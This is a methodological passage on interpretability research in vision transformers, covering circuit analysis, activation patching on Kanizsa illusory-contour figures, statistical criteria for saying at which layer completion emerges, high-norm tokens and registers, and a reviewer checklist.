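In a supervised ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10 percent of the edges preserved nearly all of the accuracy on their class. Żukowska and colleagues also looked for the circuits behind typographic attacks, in which a word written on an image makes CLIP predict that word. Suppressing the relevant directions along the edges of these circuits lowered the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1 to 2.8 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 percent.

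Another of their experiments shows why a random control matters. They used circuits for three weapon classes to stop a model from matching harmless photographs with captions that mention danger. The table shows how often the model made this mistake, including when they applied the same change to an equal number of random edges.

| Circuit | No change | Circuit edges | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
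| Assault rifle | 11.68% | 5.15% | 9.09% |
| Revolver | 11.68% | 5.69% | 9.23% |
| Rifle | 11.68% | 4.86% | 8.79% |

Random edges produced about 40 percent of the improvement. Without this control, the researchers would have credited all of it to the circuits. Similarly, weakening any head in the first layer might produce some of the shift seen after scaling L0H9.

The circuits also varied between runs. Żukowska and colleagues extracted 20 circuits per class from different samples of 128 images. Two circuits for the same class typically shared 60 to 80 percent of their combined edges, and edges that started at attention heads were the least stable. Larger samples gave more consistent circuits. The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping sets of connections can perform the same function. Finding L0H9 in a single circuit would therefore be weak evidence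 that the head is necessary.

In this kind of graph, L0H9 would have 24 outgoing edges in a 12-layer model: one to the output, 12 to MLPs and 11 to the attention inputs of later layers. Weakening these edges one at a time would test the seeding hypothesis directly. If only the edge to the output mattered, L0H9 would be directly pushing the output slightly towards black codes. If an edge to a later layer mattered more, that layer would be using the head's output to compute something else.

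### A proposed test with aligned and rotated discs

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity on one image with the corresponding activity on another. Li and colleagues used a form of it to rank the attention heads in a masked autoencoder's decoder. The design proposed below, which no known study has carried out, applies activation patching to an illusory contour in a model that receives every pixel.

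1. **Draw the pairs.** Each pair consists of a Kanizsa square with aligned discs and the same discs rotated. The discs stay in the same places, so every patch has a counterpart in the other image.
2. **Choose a measure.** Use the drawn-edge probe from the test proposed for continuity heads, with its layer fixed in advance, and call its average output at the blank gap patches $m$. If $m$ is no higher for aligned discs than for rotated ones, this measure shows no completion to explain.
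3. **Save the activations.** Run both images and store the output of every head at every patch.
4. **Patch one head at a time.** Run the rotated image again, but replace one head's output at the gap patches with its output from the aligned image. Let all later layers recompute, and calculate the share of the difference that this restores:

$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{rotated}}}{m_{\text{aligned}}-m_{\text{rotated}}}.$$

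If $m$ is 0.8 for aligned discs, 0.1 for rotated discs and 0.45 after patching, then $R=0.35/0.7=0.5$.

5. **Patch in the other direction.** Put the rotated output into the aligned run and measure how much of the edge disappears.
6. **Follow the edges.** For the heads with the largest effects, deliver the replaced output to only one later component at a time, as in Vi-CD.
7. **Test on new figures.** Repeat the measurement for the chosen heads and edges on discs of other sizes and on Kanizsa triangles, and check that the probe still responds normally to drawn edges.

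Each head's replacement output comes from a real image, so it stays within the head's normal range, which scaling doesn't guarantee. The combination of head outputs can still be unnatural, because one head's output is a response to aligned discs while the others are responses to rotated ones.

The design needs controls for both the heads and the source image. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of language models, counts an effect only if it is larger than the effects of two controls. The first control patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. The second patches the circuit's heads with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different tokens. For the Kanizsa figure, the random heads should come from the same layers as the chosen ones, and the alternative source image could show all the notches facing outwards.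 If that image restores the edge equally well, the heads are not carrying information specific to the illusory square.

Patching only at the gap would miss an earlier step in which the patches of one disc gather information about another. Patching at the discs can reveal this step, but it also transfers the direction of each disc's own notch. Another source image, with only one aligned disc, would help separate these two kinds of information. If the activations from the full square restore the edge and those from the single disc don't, the patched head carries information about how the discs relate.

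Comparing the two directions of patching also shows how heads work together. If either of two heads is enough to produce the edge, patching one into the rotated run restores the whole edge, but removing one from the aligned run changes nothing. If both heads are necessary, patching one restores nothing, but removing one destroys the whole edge. Patching in only one direction would miss one of these cases.

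## Deciding at which layer completion emerges

Applying a probe for drawn edges, the logit lens and activation patching to the same model and the same Kanizsa figures gives three curves across layers. Each curve could be used to claim that "completion emerges at layer $\ell$", but the layers can be far apart even if every measurement is correct, because the claim has at least four meanings.

### Four meanings of "emerges"

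In these definitions, layer numbers start at 1, and a template is a figure design with a fixed disc size, gap length and position. The researcher draws each template in versions with aligned, rotated and outward-facing discs.

**The edge becomes decodable.** Let $p_\ell$ be the average output, at the blank gap patches after layer $\ell$, of a probe trained on drawn edges. The measure is its advantage over the stronger control:

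$$D_\ell = p_\ell^{\text{aligned}} - \max\left(p_\ell^{\text{rotated}},\ p_\ell^{\text{outward}}\right).$$

The edge becomes decodable at the first layer where the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for $D_\ell$ is above a margin fixed in advance. The next layer must pass too, so that a single layer that passes by chance doesn't count. A reasonable margin is the largest $D_\ell$ that an untrained copy of the network reaches.

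**Decodability peaks** at the layer with the highest $D_\ell$ among those that pass the first test. To estimate the uncertainty in this peak, the researcher resamples the templates with replacement thousands of times and finds the best layer each time. The researcher then takes the smallest set of layers that together come first in at least 95 percent of the resamples.

**The model's readout settles.** For each image, the researcher finds the first layer from which the logit lens gives "square" through the final layer. Let $Q_\ell$ be the share of templates that have settled on "square" by layer $\ell$ when the discs are aligned but not when they are rotated. The denominator includes templates that never settle on "square". The readout settles at the first layer where the lower end of the interval for $Q_\ell$ is above one half. A mismatch between early layers and the output layer can make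 it settle later.

**An intervention changes the output.** The researcher runs the model on the rotated figure, but replaces the attention output of layer $\ell$ at the gap patches with the output from the aligned figure. $R_\ell$ is the share of the difference between the two figures' final scores that this restores, minus the share restored by a replacement from the outward-facing figure. By this criterion, completion emerges at the first layer where the lower end of the interval for $R_\ell$ is above a set value, such as 0.10.

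### An invented example with four answers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A 12-layer model was trained on drawn shapes to answer "square" or "no square". The researcher makes 40 templates and draws each one at ten different shifts, all smaller than a patch, which gives 400 images per version. Averaging over the shifts leaves 40 values for each calculation.

| Layer | Edge in the gap, $D_\ell$ | Settled on "square", $Q_\ell$ | Effect of patching, $R_\ell$ |
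|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | **0.20** |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 3 | **0.12** | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 7 | **0.38** | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.22 | **0.75** | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

At layer 3, the probe's average output is 0.41 for aligned discs, 0.26 for rotated discs and 0.29 for outward-facing discs, so $D_3$ = 0.41 − 0.29 = 0.12. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.095 across templates, so its standard error is $0.095/\sqrt{40}$ = 0.015. A 95 percent interval for a single layer would extend 2.02 standard errors either way. Because the researcher examines 12 layers, each interval is allowed only a twelfth of the 5 percent error rate and must extend 3.04 standard errors. The interval for $D_3$ is therefore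 0.12 ± 0.046, or 0.07 to 0.17.

The untrained copy reaches 0.05, so layer 3 passes. With the same standard error, layer 2 has an interval of 0.02 to 0.12, which includes 0.05, so it fails. The edge is therefore first decodable at layer 3.

The peak is at layer 7, but it moves to layer 8 in 9 percent of the repeats, so the data can't separate the two layers. The readout settles at layer 11, where 30 of the 40 templates pass (corrected interval 0.52 to 0.89), compared with only 7 at layer 10. For patching, a standard error of 0.02 gives intervals of ± 0.06, so the effect is already above 0.10 at layer 1 and stays above it through layer 5.

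Patching a layer can change the model's answer two layers before the edge is decodable because the earlier layer may supply information that completion needs. One of its heads could bring the direction of each notch into the gap, and a later layer could then detect that the notches line up. An early effect therefore shows that completion depends on a layer, but not that it has already happened there. Replacing the pixels would also change the answer, even though completion doesn't happen in the pixels.

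The zero at layer 12 helps confirm that the code is correct. No attention follows the last layer, so a change to a patch token there can't reach the class token.

A careful report of these results would read:

A probe trained on drawn edges first detected an edge in the gap after layer 3 of 12. Across 40 templates, its result there was 0.12 above the stronger control (95% interval 0.07 to 0.17, corrected for 12 layers), against a margin of 0.05. The probe's output was most selective after layer 7, though not distinguishably more so than after layer 8. The model's readout settled on "square" after layer 11. Replacing the attention output at the gap in layers 1 to 5 changed the model's answer.

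These results don't rule out an edge in layer 2, because the interval for that layer reaches 0.12. Repeating the whole procedure on redrawn templates would place the first decodable layer anywhere from 2 to 4.

### Mistakes that change the answer

The bias from choosing the best layer on the test images can be large. If no layer had any effect and the errors at the 12 layers were independent, the best layer's measured effect would still average about 1.6 standard errors above zero. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real bias is usually smaller.

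Testing many heads tends to make completion seem to emerge in too early a layer. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about seven of 144 heads that have no role in completion will appear to matter. Each layer has 12 heads, so if the tests are independent, at least one head in the first layer will pass the test by chance in 46 percent of experiments. The researcher might then report an effect at layer 1 that doesn't exist.

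One correction for testing 144 heads starts with the difference in effect between the aligned source and the control source for each template. The researcher flips the signs of these differences at random, using the same flips for every head, and records the largest average effect among the heads. After thousands of repeats, a head counts only if its real average effect exceeds 95 percent of the recorded maxima. A head chosen after inspecting the results still needs to be tested on new figures.

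Images made from one template are also not independent. In the example, suppose the ten shifts of a template have a correlation of 0.8. Treating all 400 images as independent would shrink the standard error from 0.015 to about 0.005. The interval for layer 2 would become 0.055 to 0.085, and the first decodable layer would move from 3 to 2. All images from a template also need to be on the same side of the training and test split, or a probe will be tested on slightly shifted copies of its training images.

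Layer numbers can be off by one or two. "Layer 3" is the fourth layer if the count starts at zero, and some software returns the input embedding as the first of 13 states for a 12-layer model. A paper should state whether its first number refers to the embedding or to the output of the first layer.

Researchers usually compare models of different depth by relative depth, $\ell/L$, the layer number divided by the number of layers. This can mislead, because if completion always takes three layers, it will emerge at 25 percent of the depth in a 12-layer model and 12.5 percent in a 24-layer one. *Discovering Implicit Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (Jacobs, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the layers of large vision transformers form blocks. The same relative depth could fall in different blocks in two models, so a comparison should give the absolute layers as well.

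### High-norm patches and register tokens

The blank patches in a gap are at particular risk of distortion. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that some vision transformers reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. In the 40-layer DINOv2-Giant, 2.37 percent of patch tokens had a norm (the length of the vector) above 150, while most were below 100. These outliers were mostly in uniform background and separated from the other tokens at around layer 15.

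Linear probes predicted a patch's position for 41.7 percent of normal tokens but 22.8 percent of outliers. Accuracy at identifying aircraft types from a single token was 17.1 percent for normal tokens and 79.1 percent for outliers. An outlier in the gap could therefore lose information about a local edge while gaining information about the whole figure. A probe trained to separate aligned from rotated figures might then succeed at that patch even if the token doesn't represent an edge there.

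One outlier can also dominate an average. Suppose three gap patches each give a probe score of 1 before the sigmoid, and a fourth, with a vector ten times as long, gives −10. The average is −1.75, although three of the four patches indicate an edge. Medians are less sensitive to outliers. A researcher who excludes outliers instead must exclude the same positions from the aligned figure and its controls.

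Only some models have this problem. In DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest sizes. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that DINOv2-Small and Base lack them, but found them in small models of other families, such as DeiT3-Small and OpenCLIP-Base. They also found patches that attract a lot of attention without having a high norm, so an attention map is not enough to identify outliers. A percentile cutoff is not enough either, because taking the top 2 percent labels some patches as outliers in any model. The researcher should plot the norms and check whether the high-norm patches form a separate group.

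In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) report that outliers appear after the MLP of layer 6 in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. A patch-level curve that peaks around that layer may therefore show only where outliers begin to erase local information. Fewer than ten neurons appear to cause the outliers. By editing the activity of such neurons, Jiang and colleagues could move the outliers to any patch, or out of the image into an extra, untrained token. As a control for completion, a researcher can use this method to clear the gap of outliers and measure the curve again in the same model. Zeroing the neurons is not a substitute, because it lowered classification accuracy by about 20 percent.

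Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers by training models with **register tokens**. Performance on tasks such as segmentation stayed the same or improved slightly. *Local to Contextually-Local Representations* (2025) reports that registers also improve the processing of whole shapes and help patches keep their positional information.

Registers don't make every patch-level measure reliable, however. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, located the patch most similar to the class token in ImageNet photographs. This patch lay within the object's bounding box in 42.7 percent of images for a supervised vision transformer without registers, 41.5 percent for one with registers, and 68.4 percent for a convolutional ResNet. Similarity to the class token is therefore poor evidence that a gap patch represents a surface. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling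 of local and global features* (2025) adds that the class token may attend mainly to the registers, which would make its attention to patches look clean but carry little information.

Information about a completed shape could also pass through the registers, so a patching experiment limited to the gap and the discs might miss it. Removing registers is a crude test of this. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) decomposed the register activations of DINOv2-Small into features. Removing the five most active features lowered the similarity to the original representation by 48.17 percent, and removing the five least active lowered it by 47.05 percent, so the damage barely depended on which features they removed. If an illusory edge vanished after such an intervention, much else might have vanished with it. For outliers the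 drop was only 0.31 percent, but they defined outliers as the top 2.37 percent of patches, in a model where Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers.

### When activations grow with depth

Even without outliers, token vectors often grow longer with depth, because every layer adds to the residual stream. This growth can change a curve even when the completion signal stays the same. The logit lens divides each token by its standard deviation $\sigma$. If an edge contributes 2 to a score before this division, it contributes 0.5 when $\sigma$ is 4 and 0.2 when $\sigma$ is 10. The curve falls even though no layer has removed the edge. The growth affects the sign of a score difference less than its size, which is one reason to define settling by the answer rather than by the height of the curve.

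Cosine similarity has a different problem. Take the tokens $(c, 1)$ for an aligned figure and $(c, -1)$ for a rotated one, where $c$ is a component that all images share. Their similarity is

$$\frac{c^2-1}{c^2+1},$$

which is 0 for $c=1$, 0.80 for $c=3$ and 0.98 for $c=10$. The two figures seem to become more alike, but the difference between them hasn't changed. The closure index subtracts one cosine from another, so it can shrink with depth for the same reason. Subtracting each layer's average token, computed on separate images, removes the shared component.

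Euclidean distance stays at 2 in this example, but it grows if the whole vector grows. Dividing by the typical distance between unrelated images at the same layer corrects for this. Varma and colleagues similarly divide all activations of one kind by their root-mean-square length. That makes layers comparable, but it uses one number for all tokens, so an outlier remains ten times as long as its neighbours.

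### Following a feature from layer to layer

Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer, so good scores at layers 3 and 7 could come from different information. A **sparse autoencoder** makes it easier to follow one signal. It approximates each token $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{z}=\operatorname{TopK}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}.$$

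TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is the activation of one feature, which may respond to something recognizable, such as a horizontal line.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained such autoencoders on successive layers of a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP and DINOv2. They then connected features in neighbouring layers. The strength of the connection from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

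$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u'),$$

where $m$ is the score of the class and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$. This estimates how much of the score depends on $u$ through $d$, without a separate intervention for each pair. Starting from the most important features in the last layer, the method works backwards and keeps the features with the strongest connections to those already chosen.

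Across 1,500 photographs, these circuits preserved 94.1 percent of the class score in the supervised model, 85.1 percent in DINOv2 and 82.3 percent in CLIP. Random features preserved 27 to 30 percent. These figures average over circuits of many sizes, so they don't describe any single small circuit.

The study did find curve detectors early in the supervised model. Each responded to a particular angle, and together they covered all angles. Kim, Kim and colleagues also traced a feature for upper-half curves, L3#801 (feature 801 of layer 3). Colour-contrast features fed a line detector in layer 1, which fed a simpler curve detector in layer 2. Lines and curves then combined in layer 3. A similar sequence exists in convolutional networks.

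The test images for curve detectors contained complete curves drawn inside single patches, so they did not test completion. One feature in the earliest layer responded to an L-shaped corner when it fitted the patch grid but not when it was split across patches. This suggests that some early shape features describe the pixels of one patch and don't link pieces across patches.

The method would need changes to study a gap. It averages each feature over all tokens, so an edge feature with an activation of 0.6 at four of 196 patches would average only 0.012. The average also wouldn't show whether the feature was active in the gap or on the discs. The autoencoders were trained on photographs and may leave up to 15 percent of the variation unexplained, which could include a faint illusory edge.

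The layer labels also need careful reading. The study annotated 200 features per layer in three models, about 6,600 in total, which implies 11 layers per model, but each model has 12. The study also calls L10 the final layer.

To follow an illusory edge across layers, a researcher could keep the patches separate, start with a feature that responds to drawn edges, and find its closest match in each later layer. The closest match is the feature in the next layer whose dictionary vector has the highest cosine similarity to the current feature's. In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, this match was always in the circuit too. If the edge feature and its matches were active in the gap only when the discs were aligned, the same signal would probably be persisting across layers. If the matches were inactive there but the probes still succeeded, the probes might be detecting something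 else.

### A checklist for reviewers

- Does the paper state which meaning of "emerges" it uses, and does its abstract use the same one?
- Did the researchers fix the measure, the threshold and the controls before looking at the test results?
- Does the claimed layer exceed the strongest control, including an untrained network, by more than the margin?
- Is there a confidence interval for the layer itself as well as for the score at that layer?
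- Do the intervals treat each template as one observation and correct for the number of layers?
- If the claim involves heads, does the correction cover every head tested, and do new figures confirm the result?
- Did the researchers choose the best layer on separate templates?
- Does the paper say what its first layer number refers to, and give both the absolute and the relative depth?
- Is there a plot of patch norms by layer, with any outliers in the gap marked?
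- Does the model have registers, and does the analysis include them?
- Does the result hold after correcting for growth in the activations?
- If an intervention works before the edge is decodable, does the paper describe that layer as a contributor rather than as the place where completion occurs?
- Are the curves for all layers available, including those that show no effect?
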